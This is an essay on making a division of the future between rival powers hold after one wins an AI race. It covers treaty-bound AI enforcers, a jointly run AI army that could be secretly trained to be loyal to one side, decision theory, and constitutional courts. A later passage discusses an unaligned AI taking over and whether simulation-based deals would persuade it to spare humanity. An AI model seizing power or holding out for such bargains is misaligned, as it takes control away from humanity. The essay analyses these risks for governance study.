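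Forethought considers devices that would both refuse to take part in a breach and punish it. Each power could give control of its retaliation to AI systems that would respond even when doing so no longer benefited that power. The Soviet Union built a crude forerunner, "Dead Hand", to allow a nuclear counterattack after its leaders were dead. AI systems could match the response to the size of the breach. Each side could also install systems able to damage its own assets if it cheated, and let the other side inspect those systems.

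A self-punishing device can deter a winner from cheating even if it might fail. Suppose the winner agreed to give up half of everything, and the device would leave it with almost nothing if it cheated. A winner with square-root values would honor the deal if it thought the device had at least a 29 percent chance of working. The threshold is 50 percent with linear values and about 8 percent with logarithmic values. The parties that most fear ruin are the easiest to hold to a deal, and they also gain the most from one.

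But the device's inspectors need to know that the system would still refuse after a real victory, which no test can fully reproduce. They also need to know that the system in use is the one they inspected, that its owner can't retrain it or switch it off, and that the owner has nothing else that could do the job. One hidden data centre running unrestricted copies could undo the whole arrangement. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that states may find intrusive monitoring unacceptable, and that they or their "lawless" AI agents might exploit legal loopholes.

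A treaty-bound AI could also be wrong about whether a breach has occurred. If a self-punishing system had a one in a thousand chance of misfiring each year, it would have a 63 percent chance of misfiring at least once in a thousand years, which is a short time for a deal about galaxies. Limiting each response would reduce the damage from mistakes but also weaken the threat. For parties that expect to keep their word, systems that refuse to help with a breach look much safer than systems that destroy things.

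### A shared army

The US and China could also jointly build an enforcer. Forethought imagines an impartial military that could deter either side from breaking the deal, run by AI systems bound to the deal's terms. Nobody has created a world police force strong enough to restrain great powers, partly because everyone would try to take control of it. Forethought hopes that this would be harder with AI systems, since both sides would design their motives and could, in principle, make them tamper-proof and easy to check.

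The enforcer could be small at first. If the US and China each had 45 percent of all military strength and the enforcer had 10 percent, the enforcer could side with the victim of a breach, and together they would outmatch the cheater by 55 to 45. But if the US grew stronger than China and the enforcer combined, the enforcer could no longer stop it. The enforcer therefore has to grow along with its strongest member, or hold enough force to defeat that member without help.

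An army that strong would itself have a decisive strategic advantage, so Premise 6 would depend on its motives instead of the winner's. If its training went wrong, both powers could lose everything to the army they had built together to protect them from each other. One power could also secretly train the army to be loyal to it, and the other might not find out. Each would want its own experts involved at every stage, and those experts would learn a lot about the other side's best technology. Neither side could test the finished army by starting a war.

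Even so, a shared army has one clear advantage over two sets of treaty-bound systems. Both powers can watch the same project from the beginning, whereas an American inspector in China has to work out what China has already built and what else it may have built elsewhere.

### Shared institutions

The powers could make themselves less able to act alone instead of building a new force. Forethought's example is the European Union, whose members gradually merged functions such as trade policy, competition rules and, for many of them, currency. One aim was to make conflict less thinkable through mutual dependence. Forethought also mentions Goldstein and Salib's proposal that major powers develop frontier AI jointly.

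Suppose the US trained the most advanced models and China made the chips that ran them. Neither could break away without losing something essential. The party in power would lose more by cheating, so in the repeated model a smaller chance of losing power would be enough to deter it. Merging in this way also requires less trust in machines than the other proposals, and governments know more about how to do it.

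Each side would have to verify that the other had no backup, such as a secret training programme in China or secret chip factories in the US. The dependence also lasts only as long as replacing a partner is slow and expensive, and very advanced AI would probably make replacement much quicker. Buying chips abroad wouldn't keep a country loyal for long if it could build its own chip industry in three months. Merging may therefore protect both sides most during the race, and least once one of them has won.

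Developing AI jointly could also protect the parties, because there would be no separate winner. If both powers own the only superintelligence and neither can use it alone, they have to run an institution together rather than make a winner keep its promise. But each still has a reason to seize control of the project, or to copy the model and leave.

### Signing a promise that may be broken

Forethought is fairly unsure whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not. It says the powers could combine several devices, but leaders might find them too strange or untested to rely on. It adds that a deal can be worth making even if it might fall apart.

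How likely a rival must be to pay before a party should sign depends partly on whether that party would keep its own word. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and the deal is an equal split. If both are equally likely to pay and have diminishing returns, any chance of payment makes both better off than the race, as long as the agreement uses no resources and doesn't change the odds. A party that is certain to pay needs a more reliable rival, because it will hand over half if it wins and may get nothing if it loses. With square-root values, it should sign only if its rival is at least 41 percent likely to pay. With logarithmic values, about 8 percent is enough, and with linear values the rival must be certain to pay.

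So a reliable government shouldn't refuse a deal just because its rival is less reliable. The danger comes from acting as though the rival's promise were certain. Suppose the honest side slows its AI programme because it trusts the agreement, and its chance of winning falls from 50 to 30 percent. With square-root values, its rival must then be at least about 58 percent likely to keep its promise if it wins for the deal to be worthwhile.

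### OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019, OpenAI promised to share extraordinary profits, and it replaced that promise six years later. It had begun as a nonprofit, and that March it set up a company that could raise money from investors. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

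Under the 100-fold cap, someone who invested $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. If the investment would otherwise have returned $50 billion, the nonprofit would have received the other $49 billion. The cap would have made little difference at ordinary levels of success, but if OpenAI had earned a large part of the world's income, it would have sent most of the gains to the nonprofit, whose mission was to benefit all of humanity.

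In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped structure with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI had said in May 2025 that the cap made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many.

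The foundation gained a claim that pays off even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. In return, it gave up its right to everything above the investors' caps, although the warrant restores some of that if the company does extremely well. This was a poor exchange for someone who valued the cap as insurance against one company owning everything, but it may have been a good one for someone who thought that outcome very unlikely.

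The OpenAI case is evidence that people who need money or allies during a race may renegotiate a promise about its outcome long before the promise falls due. It isn't an example of a winner refusing to pay, because nobody had yet earned enough for the nonprofit to collect a vast windfall, and the nonprofit got something for its claim. The attorneys general of California and Delaware watched the renegotiation and could have gone to court to protect the charity's assets, but no such officials would have authority over two great powers revising a division of the galaxies.

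## Whether a winner has reason to honour the agreement

Suppose the US has won the race and controls all 10,000 units. It had promised half of them to China, which can no longer enforce the promise. The US would gain nothing by handing them over, so any reason to do so has to come from what happened, or could have happened, before the victory.

### Keeping a promise at the cost of galaxies

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people take on the duty to keep a promise voluntarily and owe it only to those they promised. The US would therefore owe the 5,000 units to China, and couldn't settle the debt by giving galaxies to another recipient it preferred.

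Philosophers disagree about why promises bind, and some of their theories would support China's claim much more than others. Liberman (2020) surveys the best-known theories. Hume thought people should keep promises because breaking them ruins their reputation, which is a weak reason for a winner with no rivals left. Rawls thought promise-breakers free-ride on a valuable practice. The US would be doing that if the agreement protected it for years against the risk of defeat and it then refused to give China its share. T. M. Scanlon based the duty on the expectations that a promise creates. On that view, China's claim would be especially strong if it had acted on its expectations, for example by not attacking while it still had the chance.

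Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Critics have long doubted that consequentialists can explain a duty to keep a promise when breaking it would do more good, a worry Liberman discusses in *Consequentialism and Promises*. Suppose Tomasik's animal welfarists win after promising five billion galaxies to the deep ecologists, who will fill them with wild animals. Consequentialist welfarists can count the ecologists' disappointment and the damage to trust as reasons to keep the promise. But they have to weigh these against the animals' suffering in all those galaxies, and they will probably conclude that keeping their word would be monstrous.

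The welfarists could instead judge rules by their results. A rule of keeping such promises lets rivals insure one another and avoid a destructive race, so it may be the best rule to have. But by the time the welfarists win, the rule has already produced these benefits. If nobody will ever need to make such a deal again, a consequentialist will struggle to explain why the welfarists should keep following it. Their rivals can foresee this, so they may refuse to sign an agreement with welfarists who reason this way.

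The alternative is to hold that a promise binds even when breaking it would have better results, though few people think it binds however bad the results of keeping it. Someone should miss a promised lunch with a friend to save a drowning child, and the welfarists could say that five billion galaxies of suffering are a far greater emergency. But unlike the lunch plan, the treaty was made for exactly this case. Both sides knew that if the welfarists won, keeping their word would mean leaving half of the galaxies to wild nature. If the resulting suffering were enough to release them, they never really promised anything.

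The law of treaties draws a similar line. Under the Vienna Convention of 1969, a state can withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties didn't foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Victory clearly fails this test, because the parties foresaw it. The welfarists would have a better case for withdrawing if they discovered that the ecologists secretly planned to torture people in their galaxies. A discovery that insects suffer more than anyone thought is harder to judge, since the parties could have expected to learn more about animal minds. The winner would also be judging its own case, and would gain half the universe by deciding that it could withdraw.

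A promise can't excuse the parties from duties they already had. Lin's *Promising to Do Wrong* examines the puzzle that, if promises create reasons, people could promise to carry out a minor duty and then use the promise to justify neglecting a greater one. The US and China could promise to divide everything between themselves, then cite their treaty when the rest of humanity asked for a share. If the US owed them something before it signed, it might be right to give China less in order to meet that duty, though that wouldn't justify keeping more for itself.

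### Sticking to a plan

Some philosophers have tried to show that keeping agreements is rational even for people who care only about their own aims. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compared two kinds of people. Straightforward maximisers do whatever is best for them at the time. Constrained maximisers keep mutually beneficial agreements with anyone they expect to do the same. Gauthier assumed that people can partly tell which kind they are dealing with, so constrained maximisers get offers that straightforward maximisers don't.

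Suppose two powers have square-root values and even odds of winning. Total control is worth 1, a loser without a deal gets nothing, and a power deciding whether to cheat knows its rival is honest. A power that would keep an equal split gets √0.5, or about 0.71, whoever wins. A power that would cheat gets no deal if its rival sees through it, and its even chance in the race is worth 0.5. If it fools its rival, it takes everything when it wins and gets half when it loses, which is worth 0.85 on average. Honesty is better if the rival would see through a cheat at least 41 percent of the time. With the logarithmic values of the two-power example, 8 percent is enough. A power with linear values can't do better by being honest, even if its rival is certain to see through a cheat.

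This is a good reason to be the kind of power that honours the agreement, but it doesn't follow that the winner has a reason to honour it. The standard illustration is a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will be in your account before you are due to drink, and you can keep it even if you don't. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to carry it out. If you foresee this, you may not even be able to form the intention tonight.

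Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that it can be rational to make yourself irrational. For example, someone facing an armed robber might take a drug that makes them indifferent to threats. The robber then has no reason to threaten them, but what they do while drugged is still irrational. On this view, the US would be wise to make itself unable to break its word, perhaps with devices like those in the last section, but if it can still choose after winning, it should keep everything.

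Edward McClennen disagreed in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person, in McClennen's sense, chooses the best plan available and later carries it out because it was the plan, even if something else has become more attractive. People who can't do this end up worse off by their own standards, because they either miss out on good agreements or have to spend resources on binding themselves. Two resolute powers could sign a treaty without any binding mechanism. McClennen saw this as evidence that resolute people are the rational ones. The usual reply is that irrational people sometimes do better, and that benefiting from having an intention doesn't give someone a reason to act on it once they have the benefit.

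Gauthier later defended a more moderate position in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), arguing that people should carry out a plan if they are still better off than they would have been without it. On this view, you should drink the toxin, since you would be a million dollars richer and ill for a day. But for a division of the future, the view gives the wrong answer from China's point of view, because a winner that honours the agreement ends up with 5,000 units and would have had 10,000 if it had never signed. Similarly, the owner of a house that never burned down would have been richer without insurance. The winner has a reason to honour the agreement only if people should carry out some plans even after those plans have turned out badly for them.

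### The hitchhiker and the coin

Updateless choice means following the policy that looked best before you learned how things turned out. Two puzzles show what it requires.

Parfit imagined being stranded in a desert and meeting a driver who can tell whether people are lying. In the version that later writers call Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver will take you to town only if you will pay, say, $100 from a cash machine when you get there. Suppose your life is worth $1 million to you. If you are someone who would pay, you end up $999,900 better off than if you were left to die. By the time you reach the cash machine you are already safe, so paying is a pure loss, but only people who would pay get that far.

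Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a harder case. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Omega now tells you the coin landed tails and asks for the money. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing had an expected value of zero. But you will never get the $10,000, and unlike the hitchhiker, you have received nothing.

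According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, the two most familiar theories of rational choice both imply that you should refuse to pay. In causal decision theory, you evaluate an act only by what it will cause, and in evidential decision theory, you evaluate it by what it is evidence for, given what you already know. Updateless decision theory implies that you should pay.

A winner is in the same position as the person who sees tails. Say the US has won and China is asking for its share. If China had won, it would have given the US a share, provided the US was the kind of country that would have done the same. The table compares the two cases. It counts total control as 1 for square-root or linear values and uses orders of magnitude for logarithmic ones.

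| Case | Cost of paying | What the payer would have gained if things had gone the other way | Highest prior chance of having to pay at which it is still worth being a payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega's coin | $100 | $10,000 | 99 percent |
| Equal shares, logarithmic values | 0.30 | 3.70 | 92.5 percent |
| Equal shares, square-root values | 0.29 | 0.71 | 71 percent |
| Equal shares, linear values | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 percent |

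For equal shares, the last column matches the limits beyond which a favourite would have refused to sign, because an updateless winner weighs what it gives up against what it would have gained had it lost, using the odds from before anyone knew the result. It therefore honours the agreement whenever the deal was worth signing. A winner with linear values at even odds is indifferent to honouring the agreement, just as it was to signing it.

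The argument also requires the loser's behaviour to have depended on the winner's. Omega ensures this by predicting what you would do. The US gains nothing from being disposed to honour the agreement if China would have honoured it anyway, or would never have honoured it. With square-root values and even odds, the US gains only if its disposition makes China at least 41 percentage points more likely to have honoured the agreement, the same figure as in the calculation about cheats. Governments may not be able to predict one another that well. Two AI systems that could inspect each other's code might do better, but only if they could tell a system that would honour the agreement from one that merely looked as if it would.

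Many people find paying Omega absurd. In a discussion under David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Anthony DiGiovanni accepted that the hitchhiker would want to commit beforehand to paying, but saw no independent reason for the person at the cash machine to honour what an earlier self preferred. DiGiovanni cares only about the real world, where the coin landed tails. Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, replied that it would be strange for the earlier self to want to overrule the later one when both care about the same thing and the later one knows more. Wei Dai no longer fully endorses the theory, but still thinks it is better than any other specific approach.

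A variation on Nesov's puzzle makes paying look more sensible. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. People who would pay end up $9,900 richer for certain, and people who would refuse get nothing. But a winner who shares half the universe ends up with less, so the original puzzle is closer to the winner's situation.

It is also unclear how much a winner should pretend not to know. Suppose Omega replaces the coin flip with whether the millionth digit of pi is odd or even. Before you look it up, it may be reasonable to treat the two as equally likely, but one of them was never possible. The result of an AI race may similarly depend on fixed facts, such as which way of building the systems works. An American winner could say that China's approach was always going to fail, so China never had a real chance of winning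 to trade. If updateless choice means going back only to when the US knew which approach would work, the US owes nothing, but if it means going back to the signing, the US should honour the agreement. A treaty at least makes the date of signing the natural one to choose.

### Bargains nobody made

If it can be right to pay because of what a rival would have done, it might also be right to honour an agreement that nobody made. Wei Dai raised this possibility in 2014 with a puzzle about the size of the universe.

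Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares much less about later years. Both think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support only about 10^120 computing operations and a 50% chance that it can support at least 3^^^3, a number written as a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Both would gain from a bet in which Tom gives Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be small, and Eve gives Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be huge. Tom likes the bet because an extra dollar could do far more good in the huge universe.

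Wei Dai then imagined Tom and Eve as delegates in one person's moral parliament. The delegates who care about vast futures would have traded their votes in a small universe for votes in a huge one. The universe now appears to be small. If the person has to honour that trade, the delegates who care little about the far future should be in charge, even if the person finds total utilitarianism as plausible as ever. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Wei Dai described the idea as behaving as if the deal had been made, and granted that a total utilitarian may not accept the argument.

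The obvious worry is that people would be bound by bargains based on evidence they no longer believe. Suppose two delegates representing a person's theories agreed on terms because an event looked very unlikely, and it then happened. The person would have to follow a theory they may now find implausible, because of a bad forecast made years ago. One proposed solution is to honour only the bargains that the delegates would have made earlier if they had known what the person knows now. This frees the person from old forecasts, but it would also free a winner, because the US would never have agreed to share if it had known that it would win.

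A winner has a weaker case for ignoring a bargain that was really made. China and the US signed theirs, and each could have refused, whereas nobody asked Tom's delegates. An imaginary bargain also has no settled terms, so even a winner that sincerely wanted to honour the deal it would have made could pick whichever of the many acceptable divisions suited it best.

Even so, one reader of Forethought's paper suggested in 2026 that sufficiently sophisticated parties could do without early agreements. They could wait, think hard, and then set up something like an insurance company after the fire, with a payment for everyone whose house had burned down and a small contribution from everyone else. If this works, parties can still reach an agreement after the winner is known. The reader preferred this to fixing shares now, but would accept early deals if everyone understood that the later arrangement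 would replace them. The reader also admitted that some parties may not be sophisticated enough by the first time it matters. A party that prevails early and thinks like DiGiovanni would see no reason to contribute, and nobody could then make it do so.

### Would a victorious AI share?

A version of this question arises if an AI system takes over from humanity. Some writers hope that it would leave people a few stars because it had reasoned its way to something like updateless choice. Soares (2022) rejected this hope in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, arguing that people wrongly imagine that agents who follow such theories are friendly towards one another.

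Matolcsi replied with a specific offer. If humanity succeeds in building AI that shares its aims and settles much of the universe, it should run many realistic simulations of worlds where an AI has just taken over. It would then give ten planets in the real universe to any simulated AI that commits to leaving the humans on Earth alone. An AI that takes over in reality can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Suppose it only wants paperclips. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated, so it should spare humanity if it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is more than one in eleven.

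Matolcsi regards this as essentially a trade between possible worlds. Humanity gives up some planets in the worlds where it succeeds, and in return it keeps Earth in the worlds where it fails. Someone who just wants as many happy lives as possible shouldn't take this deal, because it gives up several planets to save one. Matolcsi wants it anyway, for the ordinary reason of not wanting friends and their children to die.

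In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares doubted that the successful worlds would have enough resources to honour the agreement. He treated the possible worlds as branches of a quantum universe in which every outcome happens somewhere. If humanity in a given position would need 75 lucky coin-flips to succeed, only one branch in 2^75, or about 4 × 10^22, would succeed. There are fewer stars than that within reach, so even if the survivors gave up everything they had, they couldn't secure one star for each failed branch. They might also want to rescue many other doomed civilisations, and other bidders might offer more. Matolcsi answered that what matters is the chance of success across all civilisations roughly like ours, not only across branches that split off at the last moment, and that those civilisations probably fail much less reliably.

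After Matolcsi proposed a bet and the two argued in private, Soares withdrew the objection that the simulators would waste their effort on AIs that never existed, and accepted that an AI should take the offer if it couldn't tell the difference. But Soares still expected the result to look like an AI selling humans to whoever would pay for them, including aliens with aims of their own, which could lead to a strange future rather than a good one. Soares also conceded that more than a vanishingly small share of the buyers might act out of something like a contractual obligation.

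Neither of them expects an AI to share because of decision theory alone. Somebody has to succeed in some other possible world and be willing to give up resources there. Likewise, an updateless winner has reason to share only if its rival wins in some other possible world and would share there. With logarithmic values and an 80 percent chance of winning, the US could have promised China most of the 10,000 units and still gained from the deal. The most it could have promised falls to about 880 units at 99 percent and 9 at 99.99 percent. An updateless winner therefore has reason to give very little to a loser that never had much chance of winning.

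### Promises too hard to keep

Rawls thought that people choosing principles for their society should consider what he called the strains of commitment. Their agreement is permanent, so they shouldn't accept terms they couldn't bring themselves to honour if things turned out badly for them. He used this against the principle of maximising average wellbeing, which might require some people to accept worse prospects throughout their lives so that others can have more. In his view, people who know they might lose out can't sincerely promise to go along with this.

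An early agreement to divide the future puts much of the strain on the winner. If the welfarists won, they would have to watch suffering continue across five billion galaxies though they could stop it. If they already know they couldn't bear this, they shouldn't agree to it. Signing anyway would deceive the ecologists, who might give up real advantages in return.

Matolcsi foresaw that a million years later, once the danger has passed, ten planets may seem a lot to give up for a scheme that no longer protects anyone Matolcsi knows. The promise is therefore partly an attempt to tell Matolcsi's future self to hand them over anyway. Wei Dai compared it to a child's vow to spend all the money they earn as an adult on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought most adults would keep such a vow if it covered only one part in a hundred million of their money. Wei Dai wasn't persuaded. People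 today barely notice losing such a small fraction because each extra dollar matters less to them than the last, but this may not be true of future utilitarians, who can always create more happy lives.

The same difficulty could undo a bargain between Tom and Eve inside one mind. If the universe turned out to be huge, the bargain would require the person to sacrifice an enormous amount of comfort and leisure for the far future. Someone who would burn out after a few years of this couldn't keep the bargain, so the other delegates would have no reason to make concessions in return.

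A smaller share may be worth more if the winner is more likely to hand it over. Suppose two powers have even odds of winning, and each values resources at the square root of the amount it controls. Without a deal, the loser gets nothing, and the race is worth as much to each power as a guaranteed 25 percent of everything. If they agree on equal shares but there is only a 50 percent chance that the winner will honour the deal, it is worth a guaranteed 36 percent. If they promise the loser a fifth and the chance rises to 80 percent, the deal is worth 41 percent. These probabilities are guesses, but they show why a party that fears defeat might ask for less than half. The parties could also rule out the uses of a share that the winner would find hardest to tolerate, such as keeping animals that suffer.

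### After the veil lifts

Some experiments have tested whether people keep a fair agreement once they learn that they would gain by breaking it. In *The social contract in the lab* (2015), Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi recruited 332 students in Milan and Trento and gave each group of four 60 tokens, worth half a euro each. Three active players each chose privately to take 15, 18 or 20 tokens, and the fourth player, who had no say, got whatever was left. If all three took 15, everyone received the same amount. If all three took 20, the fourth player got nothing.

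Without any agreement, about 74 percent of active players took 20 tokens and fewer than 5 percent took 15. In the other sessions, the groups first voted on a rule without knowing who would be the powerless fourth player. The vote was anonymous, groups had up to ten attempts to reach a unanimous decision, and nobody could enforce the result. All 69 groups agreed, and 63 of them chose equal shares. When these groups then played the game, 46 percent of the active players took 15 tokens and 37 percent took 20. The vote therefore had a large effect even without enforcement, though only about half the players kept to their group's rule.

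The players seem to have kept the rule mainly when they expected others to keep it. Once Faillo and colleagues took those expectations into account, the vote had no further measurable effect. Players reported their expectations after choosing, so some may have given answers that excused their choices, although a statistical test found no sign that choices were shaping the reported beliefs. Players' beliefs about what others considered right made little difference when they conflicted with what players expected others to do.

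In further sessions, the experimenters moved one active player from each group into another group after the vote. Compliance fell to 39 percent when the existing members didn't know which rule the newcomer's old group had chosen, and to 44 percent when they did. Nearly all the groups had chosen the same rule, so agreeing to the same terms was apparently not enough. People were more willing to keep an agreement with those who had made it with them. That is discouraging for a treaty that may have to be honoured a century later, when neither the people giving up a share nor the people receiving it took part in the negotiations.

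Faillo and colleagues explain their results with Rawls's idea of a sense of justice, a desire to do one's part in fair arrangements when others do theirs. In the model they use, a person's total motivation is

V = U + λF, where F = (1 + f)(1 + g).

Here U is the value of the money and λ is how much the person cares about keeping to the agreed principle. f is how far the person's own choice conforms to the principle, and g is how far they expect the other side to conform. Both run from −1 for no conformity to 0 for full conformity. If either is −1, F is zero and only the money counts.

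It is hard to say what g should be for a sole winner. Each active player in the experiment could only guess whether the other two would keep the rule, but all three faced the same choice and the same temptation. Nobody else faces a sole winner's choice, because the loser has nothing left to contribute. The winner can only ask whether the loser would have kept the agreement if it had won, which is the question in the Omega case. People may care about the answer, but the experiment doesn't test whether they do. The temptation in the experiment was also mild. Cheating raised a player's earnings from €7.50 to €10, whereas a winner who breaks an equal split doubles its share.

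In *Distributive Justice with Production and the Social Contract* (2016), Degli Antoni, Faillo and colleagues had people earn the money they divided. In each pair, one person was given six minutes to work and the other ten, at random. Under one available rule, each would keep what they produced in the first six minutes, and they would share equally whatever the luckier one produced in the extra four. If both produced one unit a minute, the luckier person would give up two of their ten units, leaving each with eight. People who agreed on a rule before knowing who would get the extra time tended to choose this one and to apply it afterwards, even when it cost them money. People who chose without this veil of ignorance didn't settle on it.

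Compliance was higher when people could discuss the rules openly before agreeing. Sacconi (2025), summarising three related experiments, also reports that people who took part in the deliberation beforehand were significantly more likely to comply. Governments could therefore involve many of their citizens in negotiating a division, instead of leaving it to a few officials. The winning side's citizens might then feel that the promise was theirs, provided they were still alive and still had some say over their government.

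## Constitutions as insurance against losing power

People who write a constitution often don't know who will govern under it. Any party involved may win the next election and find the new limits on government a nuisance, or lose and need those limits for protection. Rivals who divided the future early would take a similar risk. Countries have written enough constitutions for political scientists to compare what people in this position have done.

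The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg wanted to know why politicians would ever let judges strike down their laws. Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, argued that politicians who may lose the next election want somewhere to challenge whoever wins it. On this theory, founders give courts the power to strike down laws if

probability of losing × cost of losing > cost of putting up with the court.

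The last term covers the risk that judges will rule in ways the founders dislike. Founders who trust the judges will therefore accept a strong court even if they are fairly confident of winning, though a party that is sure of winning has no reason to want one.

Ginsburg uses the word "insurance" loosely, because the founders needn't dislike risk to want it. Suppose a court would spare the losing party 30 units of harm and deprive the governing party of 10 units of benefit. A party with linear values and a probability *p* of governing would expect to gain 30(1 − p) − 10p, which is positive if *p* is below 75 percent. Two rivals would both want this court if each had more than a 25 percent chance of governing. But if the court merely moved 10 units from the winner to the loser, two linear rivals who agreed on the odds couldn't both expect to gain, as with a fixed division.

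### What the founders of courts chose

The main alternative theory is that politicians accept strong courts to make their promises believable. If so, a dominant party should have to accept a stronger court, because smaller parties have more to fear from a dominant party. The insurance theory predicts a weaker court, because a dominant party expects to govern and wants few limits on its power.

Ginsburg tested the two predictions on 18 post-communist countries. He measured the strength of the largest party by its lead in seats over the runner-up, usually at the first election under the new constitution. He compared this lead with the number of judges on the constitutional court, the length of their terms, and whether citizens or ordinary courts could bring cases to it. Where the lead was larger, the court tended to have fewer judges, shorter terms and more restricted access, as the insurance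 theory predicts. Only the result for the number of judges was statistically significant by itself, but an index combining all three measures was also significant.

The article prints the slope for court size as −0.10, but its country figures give about −10. Courts therefore tend to have about five fewer judges where a party has a 50-point lead than where no party leads. The lead accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in court size. This is modest support from a small sample, and court size is an indirect measure of protection. Ginsburg uses it on the grounds that larger groups of judges probably make fewer mistakes.

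Belarus shows that a court's design can guarantee little. Its largest party led by only 3 points, the smallest lead in the sample, and its 11 judges had 11-year terms, the longest fixed terms. President Lukashenko took office in 1994, the year the constitution was adopted, and within about two years he had rewritten it and taken control of the court.

Ginsburg and Versteeg (2014), in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, ran a much larger test of what leads countries to let courts review laws, covering 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. Their method follows each country over time and accounts for the influence of other countries. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives the decision, and no general evidence that ideas, federalism or the spread of international norms does. This makes it much less likely that Ginsburg's first result was a quirk of Eastern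 Europe, but they did not test whether the courts protected anyone once they had the power of review.

Aydin-Cakir, in *Duration of the constitution-making process as an indicator of post-constitutional political uncertainty* (2023), objects to measuring political uncertainty by seats in parliament, because countries often write constitutions after a war, coup or revolution, when no parliament is sitting. In those cases, researchers use the results of the next election, which the founders couldn't have known.

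She proposes using the time founders took to write a constitution as a measure of uncertainty, because talks tend to take longer when no side can dictate terms and the public has time to take part. Her sample is the most recent constitution of each of 140 countries, adopted between 1945 and 2018. She counts how many of six protections for judges each contains, such as secure salaries and limits on dismissal. For a typical country where the executive led the drafting and voters approved the text, her model gives a 24 percent chance of five protections if the founders took one month and almost 60 percent if they took five years. But duration could also reflect many other things, including patience, goodwill or a better-organised public.

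Aydin-Cakir's comparison of Egypt and Tunisia shows that seat shares alone can be a poor guide to how well a constitution will protect judges. After the uprisings of 2011, the largest Islamist party held 42 percent of the seats in Egypt, 21 points ahead of the next party. In Tunisia it held 41 percent, 28 points ahead. Egypt's drafters included four of the seven protections she looked for and Tunisia's included all seven, although Egypt should have had slightly stronger protections if only the size of the lead mattered. Egypt's drafters finished in eight months, after many non-Islamist members had walked out. Tunisia's took two years and consulted widely, and trade unionists, lawyers, employers and human rights campaigners helped to break the deadlock between the parties.

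Tunisia's Islamists soon needed their constitutional insurance, because they lost the 2014 election. They gave up power peacefully, but the parties never agreed on enough judges to open the constitutional court they had promised, so no such court could rule against President Kais Saied when he suspended parliament in 2021.

### When fear of losing weakens the courts

Politicians who fear defeat can also protect themselves by making the courts help them win. Popova argues in *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies* that this happens in countries that hold competitive elections but lack settled democratic institutions. A government that may lose has more to gain from obedient judges, and competition doesn't make pressuring them any harder or riskier. The government also cares about the outcome of more cases, since disqualifying one rival candidate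 could decide a seat.

Popova compared court decisions in Russia and Ukraine on whether candidates could stand for parliament. Ukraine's politics were more competitive, but its courts were less independent. When applied to how governments treat courts from day to day, the insurance theory predicts that courts will be more independent where politics is more competitive.

Later events in the region complicate this picture. Barett (2021) found that after 2014, judges in Armenia, Moldova and Ukraine ruled against those in power more often as the ruling groups weakened, while judges in Georgia, where power stayed concentrated, remained obedient. Both findings could be right if a government that fears losing power puts more pressure on judges while it still can, and judges become independent once it can't. A race for control of the future could easily include a long period in which both sides fear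 losing but are still strong enough to corrupt any arbiter.

The legal scholar Ran Hirschl gives a less flattering account of why politicians create strong courts. In *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), a study of Canada, Israel, New Zealand and South Africa, he argues that elites who are losing their majority hand power to judges who share their outlook, so they can keep getting their way. Ginsburg uses Israel as an example of insurance. Its secular elite, facing a growing religious vote, passed two basic laws in 1992 that allowed the Supreme Court to strike down legislation. That fits Hirschl's account at least as well. The practical difference is that a court serving as insurance protects whichever side loses, while a court filled with one side's allies protects that side even when it wins.

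Neither theory quite fits Indonesia. Dramanda (2025) points out in *Refining Political Insurance* that the politicians who created its constitutional court had recently won democratic elections, rather than being long-time rulers who were losing power. President Wahid's rivals in parliament had removed him in 2001, and his successor, Megawati, feared the same fate. Her party, which held a third of the elected seats, backed a rule that a president can be removed only for breaking the law, and only after a court has examined the charge. The president, the legislature and the Supreme Court each choose three of the constitutional court's nine judges. Recent winners may therefore also want constitutional insurance if they have just seen another winner removed from office.

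Even a fair court can protect against only some losses. *The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance* (Dixon and Ginsburg, 2017) distinguishes several things that founders try to protect. In Dramanda's summary, politicians fear losing their position, losing influence over policy, and suffering revenge for what they did in office. A constitution can protect them against one of these and fail to protect them against another.

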